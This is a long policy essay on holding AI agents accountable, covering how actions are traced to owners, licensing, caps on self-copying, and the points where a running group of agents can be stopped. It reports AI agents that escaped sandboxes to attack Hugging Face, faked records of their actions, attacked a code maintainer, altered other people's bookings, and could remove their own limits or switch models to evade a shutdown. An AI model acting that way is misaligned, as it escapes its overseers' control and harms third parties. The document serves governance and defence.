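*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes the case that Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute make against AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Their case rests on the difference in possible penalties. The people who run an ordinary company have to consider fines and the chance that someone goes to prison. An M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

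Copying makes even dissolution a weak threat. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves the company's assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because the evidence could be spread over millions or billions of documents of machine reasoning. At least four US states ban legal personhood for AI, but these bans would not apply to an M-corp because it is an ordinary company run by software.

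Arbel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that every new company costs money to register and capitalise, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But registration fees alone are a weak obstacle. At $500 each, registering a thousand companies would cost $500,000, which a profitable fraud could easily cover. If each company had to hold $100,000 in capital, a thousand would need $100 million. The A-corp proposal therefore needs a substantial capital requirement, and countries that enforce one would have to keep out companies from countries that don't.

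Both sides want an identifiable human behind every AI-run company. Arbel and colleagues would accept an owner who lets AIs run the company, while Hoel and Aguirre want someone who has real control and is responsible for what it does. Hoel and Aguirre would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and use international anti-money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks. On control, Hoel and Aguirre have the better argument for now, because fines and dissolution work badly against a company that can replace itself.

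Legislators have begun to decide whether AI agents may manage companies. According to Markovic, a draft Delaware bill that would allow this has cleared a legislative subcommittee. Argentina's government announced a "non-human corporation" in June, but its bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*.

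Hoel and Aguirre admit that they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Unlimited liability like Argentina's would deter anyone with savings or a house from accepting the job, but not someone with no assets.

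## How can an agent's act be traced to a person?

Damages, insurance and unlimited liability all require an identifiable defendant. The cold store knew which firm serviced its freezers, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent may know only that a program connected from a certain internet address.

Suppose Ruth sells second-hand books, and her agent checks other sellers' prices. It starts a second agent to handle foreign websites, and the second agent copies itself to a rented server to work faster. Overnight, the copy requests so many pages from a university library's catalogue that the catalogue crashes. The library can block the server's address, but it doesn't know whom to bill or ask for an explanation. Ruth would gladly switch the copy off, but she doesn't know it exists and nobody can tell her.

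The usual clues are weak. The server's address belongs to the company that rents out the server, and another customer may have that address next week. Some services give a program an OAuth token, a digital pass that lets it act on a user's account. Chan and colleagues point out that the token works for only one service, so it can't show that the same agent caused trouble elsewhere or which agent started the trouble. The library's catalogue is open to everyone and doesn't issue tokens.

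To trace the crash to Ruth, the library would need an identifier for the copy, a credential linking Ruth to her first agent, records of which agent started which, a signature on the request, and logs that still exist when somebody asks for them.

### An identifier for each running agent

The model's name is not enough to trace an act to a person, because thousands of agents share it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes two agents that run on the same release of a model and therefore have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. The hash can be used to identify the release, but not to tell which person's agent acted.

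*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and others, 2024) proposes IDs for "instances" of AI systems, such as a single chat session, much as aviation authorities identify an individual Boeing 747. The ID would also point to information that others need before they deal with the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls this information an agent card, and suggests using identifiers to link each action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

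Anyone can fake a plain number, so the ID needs cryptography. The agent's software signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. But an agent that copies its settings and passwords to another machine will probably copy the secret key as well, and then two agents have the same identity. The deployer can prevent this by keeping the key in a separate device or service that signs messages but never releases the key. Each copy then has to request its own key.

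A central provider could issue the identifiers, as telephone companies issue numbers. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* prefers decentralised identifiers, which the owner's software generates cryptographically so that each one is unique. Ruth could create one in seconds without asking anybody, but a fraudster could create ten thousand the same way, and the identifier alone doesn't reveal who created it.

### Tying the agent to a person or firm

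Chan and colleagues call the next step identity binding and compare it to licence plates. Somebody checks Ruth's identity, for instance by looking at her passport, and issues a signed statement, called a credential, that links her to her agent's key. A credential can also name an employer or insurer that accepts some of the responsibility. It doesn't have to show Ruth's name to everyone, and might show only that a real person is responsible.

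Such a credential is only as reliable as the issuer's checks. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from it. An issuer that depends on fees from agents' owners would also be tempted to certify without checking.

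Binding an agent to a person is easier inside a company, which already knows its employees. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that every agent have a lasting identifier and a human owner with "genuine accountability". That requires more than a name in a database, because investigators could easily find an employee listed as the owner of 3,000 agents, but the employee could hardly explain what any of them did.

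### Recording which agent started which

Ruth's credential covers her first agent, but a copy of the second one crashed the catalogue. Whenever an agent starts another, the software could sign a short statement giving both identifiers, the time and the permissions passed on. An investigator could then follow these statements back from the copy to the agent in Ruth's credential.

A trail is more likely to break the more generations it covers. If each statement has a 95% chance of surviving, a trail through two generations survives about 90% of the time, but one through 20 generations survives only about 36% of the time. An issuer could avoid this by giving every new copy a credential that refers directly to Ruth, so that tracing the copy would not depend on the statements in between. But the issuer would have to approve each copy, so copies that agents make without permission would probably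 lack the credential.

Work on standards for such records has barely begun. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a session on delegation and traceability at November's meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF holds to discuss whether a subject needs a working group.

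### Signing requests to websites

The IETF has made more progress on signed requests. Websites currently recognise automated visitors by their internet addresses or by the name a program reports, which any program can fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a better method, known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google.

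The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address. Each request the agent sends carries a signature, an expiry time and that address. The library's server fetches the keys, checks the signature, and can recognise the same operator next time. It could, for example, limit the operator to one page per second, even if the agent has moved to another server.

However, Web Bot Auth alone would not lead the library to Ruth. A valid signature proves that the sender has a key published at a certain address, not who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised". They advise against keys tied to individual people, because websites could use them to track those people. The library also can't conclude anything from a missing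 signature, since most requests don't have one.

Signatures can point to the wrong party. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who intercepts it can attach it to other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare already checks these signatures for its customers and recommends an expiry of about one minute, according to the blog guide *web-bot-auth*.

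The protocol allows several signatures on one request, so Ruth's second agent could in principle sign alongside its copy. But this would show only that both had signed, not that one had authorised the other.

### Logs that outlive the agent

If Ruth's copy keeps its log on the rented server, the log disappears when the rental ends. An agent with full control of a machine can also change what is stored there, and some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions. The software should therefore send each entry to separate storage, where the agent can add entries but not alter them.

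Hashes can reveal later changes to a log if each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The owner of the log could still hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, unless an outsider has kept a recent one for comparison. Somebody also has to keep the log long enough. A host that deletes its logs after 30 days would have nothing to show investigators who arrive after three months, like the FBI in *How to Count AIs*.

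A record of what the agent read is also important. If a hidden instruction on another bookseller's website told Ruth's agent to overload the library, every signature and credential would still lead to Ruth. Only a record of the agent's inputs could lead to the page with the instruction. A concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists tracking prompts and data sources among the subjects of a planned project.

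### From the library back to Ruth

With all of this in place, the library could trace the request back in four steps. The table covers the case where the copy signs with its own key, not with a key that a provider uses for all its customers' agents.

| Step | Record needed | What the library has without it |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the copy | The signature on the request, saved in the library's log | The address of a rented server |
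| From the copy to the second agent | The statement signed when the second agent made the copy | An identifier that nobody claims |
| From the second agent to the first | The statement signed when the first agent started the second | Proof that two agents are related, but not whose they are |
| From the first agent to Ruth | The credential from whoever checked her identity | The agent that started everything, without its owner |

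If Ruth's software deletes the second agent's records when that agent finishes its task, the trail stops after the first step. Her credential still exists, but nothing connects it to the copy.

The library might then try the server company. If the agent paid with Ruth's bank card, the company could identify her from its billing records without any of the new technology. Ordinary records like these are the best evidence available for many agents today. They are much less useful if a copy runs on a hijacked machine or pays in cryptocurrency. Even the source of the Hugging Face attack was discovered largely by chance.

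### What is in use and what is still a proposal

Companies can already buy systems for identifying and controlling their own agents. Blycha and colleagues mention Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. These products work best where one organisation controls the whole system.

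Web Bot Auth is partly in use but not yet a standard. The working group was due to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's text was still the first version of a working-group draft. A companion IETF draft describes a "Signature Agent Card" that would state an agent's identity and purpose, but operators would fill it in themselves.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked the public basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include, how to revoke its keys and how to connect its actions to a person's authorisation. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In an August blog post based on these comments, NIST noted that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades. It published a second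 post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in October, but the project to demonstrate working systems was still only planned in November.

That project would not help the library at first, because Booth and colleagues limit it to companies' own agents and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Starting there is sensible, since a company can make its employees register their agents, but it leaves out the cases where a victim is least likely to know who owns the agent. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to close.

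Other organisations working on parts of the problem include GLEIF, which oversees an international system of company identifiers, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (McConvey, *Agents are going rogue*, 2026). The US government has no common system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, as the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was too early to judge whether any of these approaches would work at scale. Progress since then gives little reason to revise that assessment.

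### Registering an agent's authority

Even a complete trail to Ruth would not show what she had allowed her agent to do. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorized it to act.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in November 2026, would register each agent as a legal object attached to one or more identified people or companies. Each agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check the agent's actions against them while it runs. AULA's definition of an agent includes copies of an agent and any other agents it creates, so a copy would also need a registered basis for what it does.

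Under such a system, Ruth's terms might allow her agent to look up prices and start helpers, but not to rent servers. The server company would check the register and refuse the order, so the copy would never run. Preventing the crash this way would be better than finding Ruth afterwards. But the system works only if the server company checks the register, and only for terms that software can interpret. Software can apply a ban on renting servers much more easily than it can decide whether 300,000 page requests are a reasonable way to look up prices.

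Blycha and colleagues want organisations to admit only registered agents. A bank or a server company could do this fairly easily because it already asks customers to open an account. A public website would find it harder. Chan and colleagues note that ordinary software has no agent IDs and that tests meant to tell programs from people are unreliable, so a website that insists on IDs may turn away harmless visitors. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of AULA's limits. They list the register's governance and empirical testing as open questions.

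### Agents without an issuer, and people with many agents

An agent that runs on someone's own computer with an open-weight model has no provider to give it an ID. Its owner could apply for an ID, but has little reason to unless other people demand one.

Websites once had a similar problem with the certificates they need for encrypted connections. In 2015 a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and free of charge, and they soon became normal even for small sites. No trusted, free service like this ties agents to their owners, and one would be harder to set up. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain, which software can do in seconds. Checking a person's identity costs more and leaves the issuer holding many sensitive documents. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility of building on national digital wallets, where a government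 has already checked the person's identity.

Without such checks, one person can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. Web Bot Auth doesn't prevent this, because an operator can publish keys at any number of addresses. On Moltbook, where people had about 88 agents each on average, an agent reading 88 approving posts couldn't tell whether they all came from one person.

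With credentials, a website could tell which agents belong to the same person without learning that person's name. Each person would receive one fixed pseudonym for each website, so a site could count a person's agents, but two sites could not compare their records. People could still sell or lend their credentials, just as they might take money to act as the accountable human for an AI-run company.

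Credentials are also hard to cancel. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If someone steals a key, the operator can only remove it from the published list and wait for websites to refresh their saved copies. In Meunier and Major's sample list, a website may keep its copy for a day. At ten requests per second, a thief could send 864,000 requests in that time, all appearing to come from the operator. An issuer could instead give out credentials that expire after an hour unless renewed, but then an outage at the issuer would cut off every agent that depends on it.

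When an agent copies itself, somebody also has to decide whether cancelling its credential cancels its descendants' credentials too. If it does, one mistaken cancellation could interrupt legitimate work on hundreds of machines. If it doesn't, Ruth could cancel her agent's credential while its copy goes on using a valid one.

### Would tracing agents end anonymity?

People use agents to shop, write letters and look up symptoms, so a record linking an agent's every action to its owner would reveal much of the owner's life. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what this means for the people behind them. Chan and colleagues warn that a loss of anonymity could endanger people, hinder whistleblowing and discourage new ideas. A nurse who used an agent to send a journalist evidence about an unsafe ward would have good reason to fear such a record. Leaked logs would also help attackers,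 who could see which websites a valuable agent visits and plant instructions there.

An intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only to authorised parties, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The library would see a pseudonym, which it could block, and could ask the intermediary to forward a complaint. This would often be enough, since Ruth would switch off the copy as soon as she read the complaint. If she refused to pay for the damage, the library could ask a court to order the intermediary to name her.

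Under this arrangement, Ruth's protection depends on the intermediary's security and on the courts. A single leak could expose everyone, and a government that persecutes journalists can also lawfully demand the data. Dividing the data between two organisations, so that one holds the agent's pseudonym and the other the owner's name, would limit the damage from a leak. It would also slow investigations, and an agent can copy itself many times while lawyers argue about a court order.

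The privacy objection is convincing against a rule that every agent must carry its owner's credential, but much weaker against a rule that covers only a few risky actions. *IDs for AI Systems* considers IDs most justified where agents could have a large impact, such as when they make payments or contact people. Payments are the easier case, because banks already check who their customers are. A rule for all contact with people would cover the nurse's message to the journalist. It would be better to require credentials for moving money, renting computing power and changing other people's systems, but not for reading or writing. Ruth's agents could then have browsed the library's catalogue anonymously, but would have needed a credential traceable to her to rent a server for the copy.

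## Who should decide whether such agents may be switched on?

If renting a server required a traceable credential, a server company could refuse to run the copy of Ruth's agent until she supplied one. The company would then decide whether an agent may start, as well as record who answers for it. Managers, AI developers, platforms and governments can hold the same kind of power.

Suppose a regional bus company wants an agent to answer passengers' messages and refund tickets. When snow disrupts the timetable, the agent might start copies of itself to handle the rush. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may run and how many copies it may start.

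### Inside an organisation

In many companies nobody decides whether an agent may be switched on. In an interview with Elsayed and Jones, a healthcare specialist described what can happen when agents inherit their creators' access rights. An employee with access to patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, and the colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. By switching the agent on, the employee has given the colleague access that only the employer should grant.

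Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposes a stricter arrangement called "authorized agency" in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a March 2026 opinion piece in Undark. Before an agent starts, somebody writes down its "authority envelope", which states what it may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask. "The agent can use email" would be too vague. The bus company might write that the agent may message passengers booked on a disrupted route, refund up to $20 and start at most 20 copies of itself, and must get a person to handle any message about an injury.

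A publicly named "human-of-record" approves the envelope and remains answerable even if the agent acts outside it. This person also has "interrupt authority", the right to pause or disable the agent without being penalised by the employer. Without that protection, an employee may fear punishment for stopping an agent over a false alarm, because stopping it costs money. Each action must also be traceable to the person who authorised it.

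Schiavi's example is an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a free programming library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a post attacking him. Its operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. Under authorized agency, the operator would have had to decide beforehand whether the agent could write about named people, and could not have stayed anonymous.

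The proposal makes someone think about limits before the agent starts, and it rules out the excuse that "the agent did it". But the envelope is only a document unless software enforces it. The person who wants the agent may also approve it, and Shambaugh's critic could have authorised almost anything.

A company can require a second person's approval only if it knows which agents it has. Nearly all the specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted to start with an inventory of agents, their owners and where they run. They also wanted a card for each agent, with evidence that it has only the access it needs. In the accompanying survey, 80% of executives rated safeguards that automatically block agents as critical or highly critical, though these ratings don't show that the safeguards work.

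### Developers and platforms

The bus company also needs a model, and the developer can refuse to supply one. Developers set terms of use, limit how many requests a customer may send, and close accounts.

They can also decide which abilities each customer gets. Perez describes how Anthropic split a June 2026 release. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. The public received the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

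A similar threshold could apply to replication. Reid and colleagues suggest that deployers reduce the danger by choosing a model that isn't capable enough to replicate by itself. A deployer such as a bus company has no way to test for this threshold, and Reid and colleagues say that finding it is more a task for leading developers and safety researchers.

Platforms decide which tools an agent can use. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign their tools cryptographically, so that software can check a tool's origin before an agent uses it. But a signature doesn't show that a tool is safe, and reviewing tools by hand is getting harder. UK AI Security Institute research cited by Reid and colleagues found that, on one common type of server, the share of tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

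Payment companies could become another checkpoint. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase, so a bank could refuse payments from agents that have no approved spending limit.

None of the developer's controls work on a model whose weights people can download. Someone who has the weights needs no account, can remove the model's safety training, and can keep using the model after the developer withdraws it. The developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, but would have to find the user and go to court to enforce it.

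Large models still need expensive hardware, which many users rent, so the companies that rent it out can set conditions. These conditions will matter less as small models improve, because more people will be able to run a capable agent at home.

Private gatekeepers also have their own interests. A developer might refuse a competitor or accept a risky customer who pays well, and a customer who is turned away may have nobody to appeal to. That is one reason to ask whether governments should set the rules.

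### Permission beforehand or liability afterwards

A government can let anyone start an agent and rely on the courts if the agent does harm, which is roughly the American approach. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes that accountability generally falls on the people and entities behind the agent. The bus company could start its agent today without telling any authority.

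Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, keeps to this approach. It sets up a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order says nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

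This disclaimer limits only what the order itself authorises, so Congress could still create a licence. It also covers only the development and release of models, not the starting of agents. Even a compulsory 30-day test would happen once per model, and customers might then start millions of agents on that model. The order did not keep the government out of such decisions, since ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

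Under a registration system, the bus company would register its agent and name a responsible person before starting it, but would not have to wait for anyone to judge whether the agent was safe. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments need to build this kind of legal infrastructure as well as write rules, and gives registers of leading models and of autonomous agents as examples.

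The AI AGENT Act, a bill by US senator Mark Warner, would create a register of agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the system should be fast enough to approve new services and to restrict products that betray consumers' trust. That makes it closer to a licensing system than a simple list. The bill would also guarantee agents secure access to certain large platforms, which could give their makers a reason to register.

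Under the bill, users would authorise an agent for limited purposes and could withdraw their permission, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that technical standards would have to support withdrawal in real time, and that the FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices. But the bill covers consumer-facing agents, so it would do little about internal tests like OpenAI's.

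*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a voluntary register with three levels. The lowest gives an agent a unique identifier. The middle level adds legal protections as an incentive to join. At the highest level, the agent's backers post a bond and adopt a contract for resolving disputes. Werbach hopes the resulting information will let insurers price the risk without a government mandate. But a voluntary register will mostly attract deployers who expect to behave well, and victims would have trouble finding the others.

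A licence goes further, because the agent may not start until someone approves it. In *Should AI Agents Require a License?*, Bovell would require one only for fully autonomous agents that spend money, sign contracts or move financial assets. A separate organisation, comparable to the card network Visa, would issue the licences. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose a list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

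It would make sense to license agents that can start copies on machines their deployer doesn't control, and agents in open environments that can change other people's systems. Spending alone is a poor test of danger, because it would catch an agent that buys groceries and miss one that copies itself onto other people's machines for free. Requiring a licence for every agent in an open environment would be too broad, because that includes any agent that browses the web.

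The licence would have to cover a deployer and a type of agent, not each running copy, because no licensing office could examine an agent that exists for only 20 milliseconds. Participants in a workshop described by AI Frontiers wanted their identification scheme to work for agents that short-lived, as well as for agents that exist for 20 years.

### Limits to set before an agent starts

Whoever gives permission can attach conditions, and for agents that replicate, the most important is a cap on the number of copies. Suppose the bus company has 40 copies running on rented servers when a fault makes every copy start another one every six hours. If a shutdown order takes 48 hours to issue and carry out, the number of copies doubles eight times in that period, reaching 10,240 (40 × 2⁸). If the host refuses to run more than 100 copies for this customer, the number stops at 100.

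| Hours since the fault | Copies without a cap | Copies if the host enforces a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 |
| 12 | 160 | 100 |
| 24 | 640 | 100 |
| 48 | 10,240 | 100 |

The company might instead write a limit into the agent's own software, such as "no agent may start more than ten copies". In this example the limit would never take effect, because even the original 40 agents start only eight copies each in 48 hours, and newer copies start fewer. Limiting the total number of copies requires something outside the agents that counts them all. An agent that can edit its own settings, as OpenClaw agents can, might also remove a limit stored there.

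A host can count only the copies on its own machines. If the copies spread to 50 hosts that each allow 100, there could be 5,000 of them. To limit the total, the hosts would need a shared count and a way to recognise copies that belong to the same deployer.

A spending cap works well if all copies draw on the same prepaid budget. At 50 cents per copy per hour, 48 hours of uncapped growth would cost about $30,600. A budget of $1,000 would run out after 19 hours, with 320 copies running. Running out would also cut off the passengers, so the company would need staff ready to take over.

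Limits on running time are easy to get wrong. If each copy shuts down after 24 hours but starts another every six, it will have started at least three before it stops, and the number of copies will keep growing. To prevent this, all copies should inherit the first agent's deadline. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits mainly as a backup, for agents that keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

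Permissions should be narrow and expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that if software checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid, so they recommend checking every request. They would also prohibit agents from changing their own permissions. An agent could pass work to other agents only if the delegation is approved, or if the software records it and gives it an expiry time.

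The agent that reads strangers' messages should not be able to issue refunds. The bus company could give the messages to an agent that has no tools and can only fill in a form with a booking number and the type of request. Ordinary software would check the form against the company's records and pass it to a second agent, which can issue refunds but never receives the message. A passenger who writes "refund every ticket sold this week" might trick the first agent into filling in the form wrongly, but the form has no field for such an order. Adding a box for free text would bring back much of the danger. The drawback is that neither agent can deal with unusual requests.

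### What official guidance recommends

Most government advice leaves the final choice to the deployer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, tells organisations to assess the risks and set limits before they give the "green light". Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

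In its framework, IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it can decide. An agent with permission to delete a database can do serious damage even if it follows a detailed procedure, while one that plans its own work may be fairly harmless if it can only read data. IMDA asks organisations to consider both factors, along with whether people can reverse the agent's actions. It accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when many are running, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps.

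The cybersecurity agencies are more cautious. Their joint guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all and, if they do, give it little access at first and expand that gradually. A bank that wanted an agent to handle customers' complaints could probably justify it under Singapore's framework, but would struggle to do so under this guidance because the complaints contain sensitive data.

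Reid and colleagues, whose study the Australian government commissioned, base their advice on where the agent will operate and do not prescribe particular controls. In an open environment, a deployer can either restrict the agent to a narrow task with few tools, or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards to determine which other agents to trust. They warn that much of the infrastructure for the second option is still immature, so restricting the agent is much safer for most companies for now.

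It is difficult to judge an agent's risk from its task alone. In August, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it. The agent was risky because it could alter other people's bookings. A review of its permissions could have revealed that in advance, whereas most people would call booking a gym class low-risk.

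### The case against prior approval

The executive order says the United States refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and licences do have costs. Suppose an application costs $20,000. A bank that runs 1,000 agents under one licence pays $20 per agent, while a bus company with two agents pays $10,000 for each. Large firms can also afford specialists to deal with the regulator, so licensing could protect them from smaller competitors.

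Delay is another problem. If approval takes three months and the company changes its model every two, it will always receive permission for a model it no longer uses. Exempting all updates would be unsafe, because a new model may have abilities the old one lacked.

A licence could avoid much of this by covering the limits instead of the model. The bus company could then change models without applying again, unless the new one crossed a capability threshold. Hosts could also offer standard conditions, such as a cap of 100 copies and a fixed budget, under which anyone could start an agent immediately. Only deployers who wanted to exceed the caps, or to let agents copy themselves onto other people's machines, would have to apply, so most small firms would never need to.

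Prior approval can also create false confidence. OpenAI believed that its sandboxes isolated the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and a licensing office might have believed it too. A requirement to seek new approval after a containment failure would probably have helped more, because it would have applied before OpenAI resumed its tests in July.

The hardest objection to answer is that hobbyists will ignore the rules. Inspectors can't check every home computer, and someone who wants an agent to spread won't apply for a licence.

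Governments can still put duties on the companies that hobbyists depend on. A host can enforce a cap without knowing what the agent is for, and a payment company can refuse payments above a spending limit. These duties don't reach agents that run entirely on their owners' machines or on hijacked ones. So a licensing system that relies on hosts will cover a shrinking share of the danger if small models improve as quickly as Zhou and Freeman expect.

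## Where can a running group of agents be stopped, and who controls each point?

A cap on copies limits how large a group of agents can grow, but somebody may still need to stop the ones already running. In a hypothetical case, a travel agency's agent watches hotel prices and moves customers to cheaper rooms. A fault makes it copy itself until 100 copies are repeatedly rebooking the same customers. Sixty run on one company's cloud servers and 25 on another's, and all 85 use the same model, which its developer hosts. The other 15 run a downloadable model on private computers whose owners haven't noticed them.

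### The stopping points

Perez lists six points where someone can stop a running agent. Different firms usually control them, and stopping it at any one point leaves something running.

| Stopping point | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | The model issues no new instructions | Instructions it has already issued |
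| Connections to tools | The deployer | The agent loses access to a service | The agent program, which may retry or use another service |
| The server running the agent program | The deployer or a cloud company | That copy of the program stops | The model, and any copy that starts elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The model answers no more requests | The agent programs, and actions already under way |
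| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Machines lose the computing power they need | Processors that customers already own |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | All equipment on that supply stops | Effects on other people's systems |

The model's provider can stop output for a single account, whereas taking the model's servers offline would also cut off every other customer. For the travel agency, the quickest step is probably to cancel the password the copies use on a booking website, but a copy that loses access to one website may try another.

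Controls built into processors are still a proposal. Export rules restrict who can buy advanced chips but not what buyers do with them. Researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews a licence key. Somebody would still have to decide when to refuse a renewal. Cutting the power is cruder and can corrupt the logs that investigators need.

The channel agents use to communicate is another stopping point, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Whoever runs the channel can close it, which stops agents from exchanging plans and files but leaves them running. The effect may not last, since OpenAI's agents replaced the message board they lost.

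### How many of the 100 copies can each company stop?

The model's provider can stop 85 copies by refusing their requests. The first cloud company can stop 60 of those 85 by shutting down the servers they run on. The second cloud company can't stop any copies beyond the 85 either, so the three companies together can still stop only 85. The 15 copies on private computers don't depend on any of these companies.

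| Who acts | Copies that stop working | Agent programs still running |
|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | 85 | 100 |
| First cloud company | 60 | 40 |
| Model's provider and first cloud company | 85 | 40 |
| Model's provider and both cloud companies | 85 | 15 |

The number of programs still running matters because a program that has lost access to its model may resume with another. According to *Model failover*, in OpenClaw's official documentation, when a model's provider fails, OpenClaw first tries other login credentials for the same provider, then moves to the next model on a list in its settings. Scheduled jobs can also use this list, but OpenClaw doesn't switch models if the user has chosen a particular one for that session.

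Switching models is an ordinary reliability feature that keeps customers' software working during an outage. Cloudflare's *Fallbacks* describes a similar service, which sends requests to a backup provider after an error or a long delay. But a provider that deliberately refuses an agent's requests also returns an error, so the software may switch to the backup then too. If the travel agency had listed a backup model, all 85 copies could be working again within minutes. Shutting down the servers as well would prevent this.

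A commercial dispute in April showed how many agents a provider can affect at once. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions to power OpenClaw and similar tools. Anthropic did this because of costs and capacity, not safety, and customers could continue if they paid separately for their agents' use of the model. To halt agents for safety, a provider would have to block that separately paid access too.

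The 15 copies on private computers are the hardest to stop because somebody has to find each machine and persuade its owner to act. They could also rebuild the group. If each copy started one new copy a day, the 15 would become 120 after three days, more than there were before the halt.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a dangerous system sound like a purely technical problem. Any arrangement for stopping one also has to settle who may use the switch and when. Perez therefore asks what can be halted, who may halt it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts.

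Anyone present may stop an escalator by pressing a red button, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a station in Massachusetts passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later.

The travel agency's copies are much harder to stop. A hotel receptionist may be the first to notice the problem, when one guest has 30 bookings, but can't stop any of the agents. Each cloud company can shut down its own servers, but to the company the copies look like any other busy program. The model's provider can see requests from 85 copies but doesn't know what the agency wanted them to do. The agency knows what it wanted, but it may be the last to hear that something is wrong.

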